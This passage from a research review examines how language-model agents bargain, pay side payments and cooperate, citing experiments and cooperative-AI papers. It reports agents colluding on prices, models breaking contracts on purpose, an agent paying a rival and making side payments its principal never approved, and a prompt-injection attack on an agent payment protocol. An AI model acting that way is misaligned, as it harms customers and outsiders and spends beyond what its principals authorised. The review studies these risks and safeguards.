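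It is not entirely clear how the games differ. The thesis reports the strongest signs of exploitation in item division and treaties, whereas Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that treaty bargaining was more robust to gaps in capability than the other two games. In the budget game, coordination was the main problem when money was scarce. The conference version of *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* reports that a more capable model sometimes did worse when the parties' interests conflicted strongly.

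In the folding bike example, a better agent can increase the surplus and still hurt the other side. Suppose two equally capable agents agree on $60 without delivery, so the owner and the buyer each gain $30. The buyer then switches to a stronger agent, which gets delivery included at the same price.

| | Owner's gain | Buyer's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$60, no delivery** | $30 | $30 | $60 |
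| **$60, with delivery** | $25 | $45 | $70 |
| **$70, with delivery** | $35 | $35 | $70 |

The stronger agent found the better terms, but they left the owner worse off. Raising the price by any amount between $5 and $15 would leave both sides better off than at the start. An agent that only maximises its own user's gain has no reason to offer such an increase unless the owner would otherwise refuse.

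In Liang and Xu's supply chain experiment, a buyer and a seller agree on a quantity and a total payment, which separates the size of the surplus from its division. GPT-5.2 kept about 65% of the surplus when it sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, but GPT-5-mini kept only 48% when it sold to GPT-5.2. These mixed pairs captured as much of the possible surplus as pairs of identical models did, so the weaker model's loss came entirely from the division.

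Capability predicted bargaining results less reliably between companies. Against the other two companies' flagship models, Gemini 3 Pro kept 48% of the surplus as seller, GPT-5.2 kept 43% and Qwen3-Max kept only 27%. When Qwen3-Max played itself, the buyer got 91% of the surplus, probably because Qwen3-Max was such a weak seller.

Instructions mattered more than a model's capability or the company that made it. Liang and Xu told both agents how much each side's payoff would shrink with every round of delay. In games between the two OpenAI models, buyers got about 67% of the surplus when delay mainly reduced the seller's payoff, and about 26% when it mainly reduced the buyer's.

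Giving a model more time to reason has not helped much. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that larger reasoning budgets did not reliably improve results. Liang and Xu found that GPT-5.2 reached agreement sooner with more reasoning, but neither the surplus nor the way it was split changed significantly.

### Business school cases

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) adapts six cases from business school negotiation courses. Only some of them give the parties a way to increase the surplus.

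| Case | What the parties negotiate | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| **SnyderMed and Hire Talent** | A job offer, including salary, bonus, start date, location and benefits | Creating value and claiming it |
| **IP License** | An upfront payment and a bonus if regulators approve an invention | Creating value and claiming it |
| **Service Quote and Main Street** | A single price | Claiming value |
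| **Site Purchase** | A price, when the parties' requirements for the site conflict | Walking away |

In SnyderMed, 23 pairs of students achieved 87.4% of the largest possible surplus on average. Zhu and colleagues compared them with 13 models, each playing 20 games against a copy of itself. Three models did significantly better than the students: GPT-5 (96.0%), Gemini 3 Pro (95.3%) and Grok 4 (94.3%). Four did not differ significantly from the students, and six did worse, including Claude Opus 4.5 (80.0%) and GPT-4.1 (80.5%). The 13 models are not a typical sample, because an earlier screening had removed any model that agreed to a deal in Site Purchase.

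Zhu and colleagues then added software that made each agent track what the other side seemed to want and plan its next move. With this software, no model did significantly worse than the students. Claude Opus 4.5 rose to 90.3%, while the best models hardly changed.

These averages include only games that ended in a verified agreement, which overstates the performance of some of the weaker models. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average rose from 75.4% to 86.0% with the added software, but the number of its games that ended in a verified agreement fell from 20 to 12. If the other eight games produced no surplus, its average over all 20 would have fallen to about 52%.

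GPT-5 also negotiated directly with trained students. In Main Street, where the only issue was the price of a property, it got 60.3% of the surplus on average. In Hire Talent, a job negotiation, GPT-5 had the added software and the students had just had lessons on trading across issues. The students got 53.8% of the surplus, a lead that could be due to chance. Both results measure only how the surplus was split, and an agent can get a large share of a small surplus.

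Claude Opus 4.5 shows how much the two skills can differ. It was among the worst at creating value with a copy of itself, but it ranked first for its share of the surplus when different models played the job and licence cases. It ranked eleventh of 13 when bargaining over only a price.

### Bad deals accepted and good ones missed

An agent that cannot tell when it is losing will accept too little compensation. Liang and Xu told agents to reject any contract with a negative expected profit, then counted how often one side accepted one anyway. In the 2,160 baseline negotiations, each model played a copy of itself.

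| Models | Share of possible surplus | Share after the cost of delay | Contracts that lost one side money |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagship** | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| **Mid-tier** | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| **Baseline** | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |

The flagship models' advantage disappears in the second column, which counts the cost of delay that Liang and Xu had announced to the agents, because the flagships took longer to agree. That cost is somewhat artificial, since a round between two programs takes seconds, so the first column is probably a better guide to whether the agents can find good terms.

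Nearly all the loss-making contracts came from GPT-4o mini (36.2% of its negotiations) and Qwen2.5-14B (20.0%), two models that do not reason before answering. The third baseline model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, can reason and had a rate of 2.9%. This suggests that some reasoning helps, even if additional reasoning does not. However, the two worst models were also the oldest, which could also explain the difference.

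In 79% of the loss-making contracts, a buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn. This mistake is easy to make when demand varies. Suppose a buyer orders 40 units to resell at $60 each, and demand averages 40. If every unit sold, revenue would be $2,400. With the variation Liang and Xu used, about four units go unsold on average, so expected revenue is about $2,160. A buyer that pays $2,300 because it assumes every unit will sell expects to make $100, but it will lose about $140 on average.

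How often a model sells at a loss also depends on the buyer. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations between five models over the price of consumer goods. In a third of them, the seller's minimum was above the buyer's maximum, so any sale would lose money for at least one side. GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 2.3% of these cases on average across the five buyers, but in 11.5% when the buyer was OpenAI's o3, so practically all of its losing sales must have been to o3. The same is true of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which sold to o3 at a loss 9.5% of the time.

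When a good deal was possible, hard bargaining did not prevent agreement. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its minimum price and then came down quickly. It got 77% of the surplus and completed 95.6% of the sales. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest and got only 24% of the surplus, yet it had the lowest completion rate of any buyer, at 86.4%. Conceding readily therefore does not necessarily make an agent better at reaching agreement.

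### What training changed

Bergemann and colleagues also trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The models first learned to imitate transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with itself. Each then negotiated repeatedly with GPT-4.1, and reinforcement learning made its more successful behaviour more likely. The table gives some of the results against GPT-4.1.

| | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement |
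|---|---|---|---|
| **8B model as buyer: share of surplus in completed deals** | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| **14B model as seller: worthwhile sales completed** | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |
| **8B model as seller: losing sales when no good deal existed** | 4.0% | 0.5% | 4.0% |

Imitation training taught the models to hold out for better terms. This helped the 8B buyer, which also completed more purchases than before, but the 14B seller held out too much. Imitation-trained sellers got at most 68% of the surplus from completed sales in any price range. Even at 68%, a seller that completed half its sales would earn more per sale than before training, but its share of the total available surplus would fall from about 38% to about 34%. Its buyers would also be worse off.

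Reinforcement learning reversed most of these changes. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which gave a model more points for a larger share of the surplus and none for walking away. This part of the reward also gave no points for accepting a losing deal, so it did not favor walking away over selling at a loss. Against o3-mini, which the models had not faced in training, the 8B seller's rate of selling at a loss rose to 6.5%, higher than before any training.

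Counting losses as zero in the reward would also be a problem for learning about compensation. In the game of Help and Decline, a player who accepts half a point to help ends up worse off than one who declines. If the reward is zero for both choices, training cannot teach the player to refuse. Bergemann and colleagues suggest penalising losses explicitly. Reinforcement learning can still help, since Jiang and colleagues used it to improve a small model's trades across issues.

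### Does skill at haggling carry over to side payments?

A price is a transfer, so these experiments test part of what a side payment requires. An agent has to know what a deal is worth to it, estimate what the other side will accept and settle on an amount in between. Stronger models are clearly better at working out what a deal is worth to them. In PieArena's multi-issue cases, GPT-4.1 calculated payoffs correctly 5.4% of the time, compared with 99.6% for GPT-5 and 100% for GPT-5.2. So if the newer models misprice compensation when they know all the payoffs, poor arithmetic is unlikely to be the reason.

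The licence case comes closest to a side payment because part of the money is conditional. Suppose the inventor thinks approval has a 60% chance and the firm thinks it has a 20% chance. By their own estimates, a $100 bonus on approval is worth $60 to the inventor and costs the firm $20. If the inventor accepts $40 less upfront for the bonus, each expects to be $20 better off.

Skill at haggling over a single price was a poor guide to performance on the licence. Without the added software, GPT-5 ranked first on the single price but eighth on the licence, while Claude Opus 4.5 ranked eleventh on the price and second on the licence. Across all 13 models, the correlation between the two rankings is only about 0.24, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Many scores were close together, so chance explains some of the difference between the rankings. Still, if the skill transfers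 weakly between two cases that both involve money, there is little reason to assume that it extends to situations where nobody has mentioned payment.

The licence case also doesn't test whether agents can think of a side payment themselves, because the instructions list the bonus as a term to negotiate. Nor does it test whether they can tie a payment to what the recipient agrees to do, as side payments usually are, because the bonus depends on a regulator's decision. Bergemann and colleagues' agents had slightly more freedom, since they could attach a "side offer" to a price and their instructions encouraged them to explore bonuses and bundles. But the score counted only the price, so an agent could promise extras without lowering its score.

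Haggling and compensation can also conflict. A skilled haggler looks for the least the other side will accept. To compensate someone, an agent must first notice that they would lose, which may not be obvious when the loser is a third party whose vote it needs. Ali's proposers could see every group's payoffs and still proposed plans that one group was bound to veto. Cosentino and colleagues conclude from their car sale that understanding what others want and acting on it strategically are separable abilities, so improving one need not improve the other.

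TERMS-Bench, the test of haggling with a programmed counterpart, supports that conclusion. Zhang and colleagues found that the best model got 3.7 times as much of the surplus as the worst. But every model did worse when the counterpart's language contained genuine clues about its position. Friendly language led the models to concede too much, and signs of pressure made their behaviour erratic.

To test progress directly, experimenters could give successive generations of models a game like Ali's, with transfers allowed but not suggested. If stronger models offered payments more often, that would be much better evidence of progress than a higher haggling score. The same game could test whether training helps, provided the final test used different stories and payoffs from those in training, so that a model could not succeed by repeating a memorised offer.

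### Which generations of models the evidence covers

The strongest models have mostly faced tests in which payment was already part of the deal.

| Experiment | Newest or strongest models tested | How payments entered |
|---|---|---|
| **Ali's votes** | Qwen3-Next-80B, GPT-4.1 | The rules did not allow them |
| **CT-Bench** | Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 | Agents could pay for help with chips, moves or points |
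| **CoopEval** | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash | The rules asked for a payment contract |
| **Bergemann and colleagues** | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro | As a price |
| **PieArena** | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 | As a price, salary or bonus |
| **Supply chain** | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max | As the payment for an order |
| **TERMS-Bench** | Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.20 | As a price |
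| **ContractSim** | Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol | As instalments for deliveries |

Of these, CT-Bench comes closest to testing whether models can buy help from someone who would otherwise lose by giving it. Its results may already be out of date, because all its models date from 2025 and developers have released newer ones than any in the table. PieArena's arithmetic results show how quickly a weakness can disappear.

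Improvement is less certain for failures that do not come from weak arithmetic. The ContractSim models are the newest in the table, and they still often broke contracts on purpose. More capable agents may be better at working out what a promise is worth but no more likely to keep it.

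## Why do these skills matter for cooperative AI?

Cooperative AI is the branch of AI research that tries to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) sets out this aim and contrasts it with the problem of getting one machine to serve one person. It focuses on interactions between two or more principals, the people or organisations that agents act for.

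*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that agents can serve their principals faithfully and still end up in a damaging dispute. The paper uses "conflict" for any outcome short of the Pareto frontier when the parties' interests partly differ. By that definition, two agents that overlook a worthwhile side payment are in conflict, though a much milder one than a lawsuit or a war.

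Both works discuss bargaining and commitment, skills that side payments require. Hammond and colleagues warn that even with better AI, parties may still miss deals because of private information. Dafoe and colleagues note that one player can resolve a Prisoner's Dilemma by binding itself to cooperate if and only if the other does. They discuss transfers mainly as part of rules, such as those of some auctions, that make honesty each agent's best policy. Hammond and colleagues describe programs that learn to pay each other for cooperating, but in early 2025 these methods still worked only in fairly simple games and had hardly been applied to language models.

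### Cooperation without goodwill

Tewolde and colleagues argue that training or telling agents to be kind only works if developers and users choose to do it, and that pressure to earn more tends to push agents back towards defection. Users also may not want a kind agent. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* gives the example of an agent with access to a user's bank account. The user would not want it to donate the money to charity, or to accept a bad deal because the other side asked nicely. A side payment that leaves both users better off avoids this problem, since neither has to make a sacrifice.

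Tewolde proposes a wider research agenda on "cooperation infrastructure", meaning rules and tools that make mutually beneficial outcomes stable without changing the agents' preferences. Examples include contracts, mediators and reputation systems. The goal is to compare them so that a marketplace designer can choose between them.

The most encouraging result so far comes from the simulation in which models that earned more became more common. With contracts, this selection for selfish success strengthened cooperation, raising the average score from 0.80 to 0.999, where 1 is the score for full cooperation. Without any mechanism, the average fell from 0.07 to 0.02 because GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperated, died out. However, these contracts cost nothing to write or enforce, and the games had no outsiders whom a contract could harm.

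In a less reassuring early result, agents cooperated more when they learned that their partner tended to make similar decisions, but a random similarity score had much the same effect as a meaningful one. A dishonest partner could presumably exploit this by faking the score. Tewolde suggests publishing a "mechanism card" for each mechanism, listing its requirements, its theoretical guarantees and the safety failures testers have observed.

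### Making agreements cheaper

Coase's argument assumed that bargaining costs nothing, which is rarely true when people bargain. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents could make this assumption much more realistic by finding prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and monitoring compliance at very low cost. Some deals that nobody attempts today would then become worthwhile.

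Suppose 100 households would each pay up to $20 to get rid of a bakery's smoke, and a filter costs $1,200. The filter is worth $2,000 to the households, so the surplus is $800. If reaching an agreement takes $10 worth of each household's time, the bargaining costs $1,000 and the deal isn't worth making. If an agent can bargain for $1 per household, $700 of the surplus remains.

Agents can also be more patient than people. Shahidi and colleagues imagine one that starts negotiating in January 2026 for a summer 2027 rental, while handling many other negotiations. Agents could also make awkward questions safe to ask. If every job applicant's agent asks every question the law permits, a question about maternity leave reveals nothing about the applicant.

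Obadia (2026), in a research programme document for a British public funder, also hopes for agents that act as people's "faithful representatives" and cheaply negotiate and verify agreements for them. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* describes a trial, partly inspired by Krier's essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, in which agents are to propose dinners for people at a gathering and negotiate decisions for the group.

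Easier negotiation would remove only one obstacle, because households could still gain by understating how much the smoke bothers them. In the bakery example, an equal share of the filter costs $12. If an agent says the smoke doesn't bother its household, that household saves $12 and still gets clean air, provided enough of the others pay. If too many agents say this, the households won't raise enough money for the filter.

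Low costs can also create problems. Shahidi and colleagues note that employers may receive so many AI-written job applications that good candidates become harder to find. One remedy is to charge for actions that impose costs on others. For example, the internet company Cloudflare now lets websites charge AI agents that collect their pages. Shahidi and colleagues leave open whether agents will make people better off overall or merely shift money between them.

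### Deals that harm outsiders

Dafoe and colleagues expect large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill to do more good than harm. They argue that cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, while harm to outsiders is a secondary effect, and that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when everyone has them. They present this as a hypothesis, and one can easily construct cases where the harm to outsiders is as large as the benefit to participants.

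The folding bike is worth $30 to its owner and $90 to the buyer. Suppose a second buyer values it at $80. If the buyers compete, the first has to pay about $80. The first buyer's agent could instead pay the second buyer $10 to withdraw, then bargain the owner down to $60.

| | First buyer's gain | Second buyer's gain | Owner's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Buyers compete** | $10 | $0 | $50 | $60 |
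| **Second buyer takes $10 to withdraw** | $20 | $10 | $30 | $60 |

The payment is a Pareto improvement for the two buyers, who each gain $10, but it costs the owner $20. The agents showed every skill this report looked for, including spotting an opportunity nobody had mentioned.

Contracts can do the same for sellers. Suppose the players in *CoopEval*'s Prisoner's Dilemma are two shops. Cooperating means keeping prices high, and defecting means undercutting the other shop. The contract with *t* = 2 then makes high prices the best choice for both shops. Customers pay more, but the payoff table doesn't include them, so a benchmark would count the result as a success.

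Pricing software can collude even without such contracts. Hammond and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, where the adoption of pricing algorithms raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors. Language models also collude, at least in simulations. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) reports that GPT-4 pricing agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and that sellers in a simulated auction market colluded much more when they could message each other. Side payments could make collusion easier when firms would gain unequally from it, because those that gained most could compensate the rest.

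The simplest safeguard is to tell agents not to collude. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of patient agents set prices 22% or 57% above the competitive benchmark, depending on the model. With a plain instruction to avoid collusion, patient agents set prices 29% below the benchmark. But *Sticky Collusion* (2026) cites an experiment where firms chose quantities, and there a rule in the prompt was unreliable while an enforced rule worked.

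Enforcement requires someone to detect the collusion. The key evidence is whether rivals would punish a firm that cut its price. High prices alone are not proof, according to *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026), because agents may have misread their market. Reading the agents' reasoning is not enough either. In one test described in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, the model with the most faithful written reasoning still kept prices above the competitive level.

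A written payment contract should be easier to detect than a silent understanding, and a platform could refuse to enforce contracts that fix prices. The type of penalty would also matter. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) draws on a model by the economist Joseph Harrington. In that model, damages that rise with the overcharge lower the price that an established cartel eventually settles on, but a fixed fine doesn't change it.

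Most of these tests used simulated markets and looked at prices rather than payments among the colluders. *When Transparency Backfires* (2026) uses a game that allows such payments. Agents contribute to a common pool, a leader can punish those who hold back, and any agent can send the leader money with a note attached. A bribe moves money from one agent to another, so it doesn't change the group's total payoff. Someone who looked only at that total would notice the bribery only if contributions fell.

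### Threats made in order to be paid off

When Help and Decline includes a third action, Harm, which lowers player 2's score by 8 points, player 1 could threaten to use it and accept 3 points to refrain. Binding promises help extortionists as well as honest traders. Hammond and colleagues note that ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays, is more effective if the hacker can guarantee to restore the data.

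One defence is for player 2 to commit never to pay. Suppose player 1 has committed to carrying out the threat if player 2 refuses. Player 1 gets 4 points if player 2 pays and 0 if player 2 refuses, compared with 1 point for making no threat. Threatening is worthwhile only if the chance of payment is above one in four, so player 1 does better not to threaten a player 2 with a firm reputation for refusing. The danger is that both players commit before either knows what the other has done. Player 1 then carries out the threat and gets 0 points, while player 2 gets −8.

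A second defence is to limit the commitments that agents can make. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that commitments requiring everyone's consent may favour cooperation over coercion. A platform could enforce contracts that both sides sign and refuse to enforce one-sided threats. Player 1 then could not bind itself to Harm, which lowers its own payoff by a point. It could still bluff, and if player 2 believed the threat, it might sign a contract to pay 3 for player 1 not choosing Harm, which would look like ordinary compensation. *CoopEval*'s contracts require consent, but its games were not designed to test extortion.

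*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) takes another approach, in which a principal gives its agent an extra goal, called a surrogate goal, to draw threats away from things that matter. For instance, player 2's principal could make its agent care as much about protecting a worthless token as about avoiding the loss of 8 points. Player 1 could then threaten the token, and if bargaining broke down, the principal would lose nothing of value.

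But the agent would have to give in as often as before, or player 1 would go back to threatening the 8 points. A surrogate goal therefore limits the damage from failed threats without making extortion less profitable. The experiments tried to instil such goals by prompting and fine-tuning, and used written scenarios with and without threats. They did not test bargaining with an opponent who is looking for weaknesses.

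### Stronger agents and weaker ones

In Help and Decline, both players could accept any payment between 1 and 10. A strong agent acting for player 2 might work out that player 1 would accept 1.10, leaving player 1 with 0.10 of the surplus of 9. This is still a Pareto improvement, but if stronger agents win most of the surplus in deal after deal, as the evidence on mixed pairs of models suggests they might, the people they represent will become steadily better off than people with weaker agents.

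Hammond and colleagues suggest that governments could subsidise access to AI to prevent "agentic inequality". Subsidies may be unnecessary, since Shahidi and colleagues expect good agents to be cheap because software costs almost nothing to copy. But they add that if an agent bargains better with more computing power, its price could rise with the stakes. People might also rely on an agent that the platform where they shop provides for free, and that agent could steer them towards deals that suit the platform.

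Equally capable agents can still divide gains unequally, as Qwen3-Max did when it reached one-sided deals with copies of itself. A default rule, such as Geffner and colleagues' equal split, would set the shares directly, but agents with private information could understate their gains to get a larger share. Tewolde's group is now studying whether cooperation mechanisms expose weaker agents to exploitation.

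### Spending without permission

Suppose the first bike buyer had told their agent to spend no more than $90. The agent could pay a rival $10 and the owner $60, for a total of $70. That is within the limit and less than the $80 that honest competition would have cost, but the buyer might still be appalled to learn of the side payment. A spending limit controls how much an agent pays, but not whom it may pay or for what.

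Shahidi and colleagues regard knowing when to act alone and when to consult the principal as a central problem in designing agents. One cautious rule would let an agent agree on a price with the seller of what it was sent to buy, but require the principal's approval before it pays anyone else. Software outside the model would have to enforce the rule, because the other side may try to talk the agent out of it. But frequent requests for approval would use up the time agents are supposed to save.

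Researchers have begun to test parts of this. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) examines whether agents respect their principal's private limits and hold their position against ultimatums and false urgency. It also counts refusing everything as a failure, since an agent that never makes a deal is useless. Liu and colleagues found that current models resist obvious attempts to exploit a contract, but called for tests against attackers who adapt. *SoK* (2026), a survey of payments between agents, cites a study in which researchers used prompt injection (instructions planted in text that an agent reads) to attack Google's payment protocol for agents.

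If an agent overspends, someone has to bear the loss. Shahidi and colleagues describe an unresolved choice between holding people responsible for using an agent carelessly and holding its developer responsible regardless of fault. Neither rule would cover a payment that was authorised but unwise, and an agent could sign many bad contracts like those in ContractSim without exceeding any limit.

### Losses that money cannot make good

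*CoopEval*'s contracts move payoffs between players one for one, so a large enough payment can cover any loss. Outside the game, payment can't cover every loss. Suppose a data centre's agent offers each neighbour $2,000 for consent to run diesel generators, and one neighbour has severe asthma. If that neighbour's agent treats clean air like any other term, it will name a price, and at that price the deal will look like a Pareto improvement. But the money won't undo the damage if the fumes put the neighbour in hospital.

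Dafoe and colleagues mention in a footnote the related difficulty that parties may fight over something they cannot divide. Some theorists reply that the parties could draw lots, as long as the loser is bound to accept the result. That might settle a dispute between two heirs over a house, but it would not help the neighbour.

A stronger safeguard is to make some rights impossible for an agent to sell. The law or a platform could rule out certain trades for everyone, and principals could add their own limits. Those added limits rely on the agent knowing what its principal cares about. Shahidi and colleagues observe that people can't state all their preferences in advance, so the neighbour may never have mentioned the asthma. They also observe that it is easier to represent someone selling a house, who mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, than someone buying one.

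There is little evidence on how agents would respond to offers for something they must not trade, because most experiments reward them with points or money. A simple test would be to give an agent such an item, then keep raising the offer to see whether it gives in.

When the stakes are high, Hammond and colleagues recommend keeping people involved in the decision, but they warn that having a person present does not guarantee control. In 2003, during the Iraq war, an automated American missile defence system targeted a British plane. The system's operators had one minute to override it, but they trusted the system, and both people on board the plane died. Someone who approves dozens of agents' deals a day might not check each one much more closely than those operators did.
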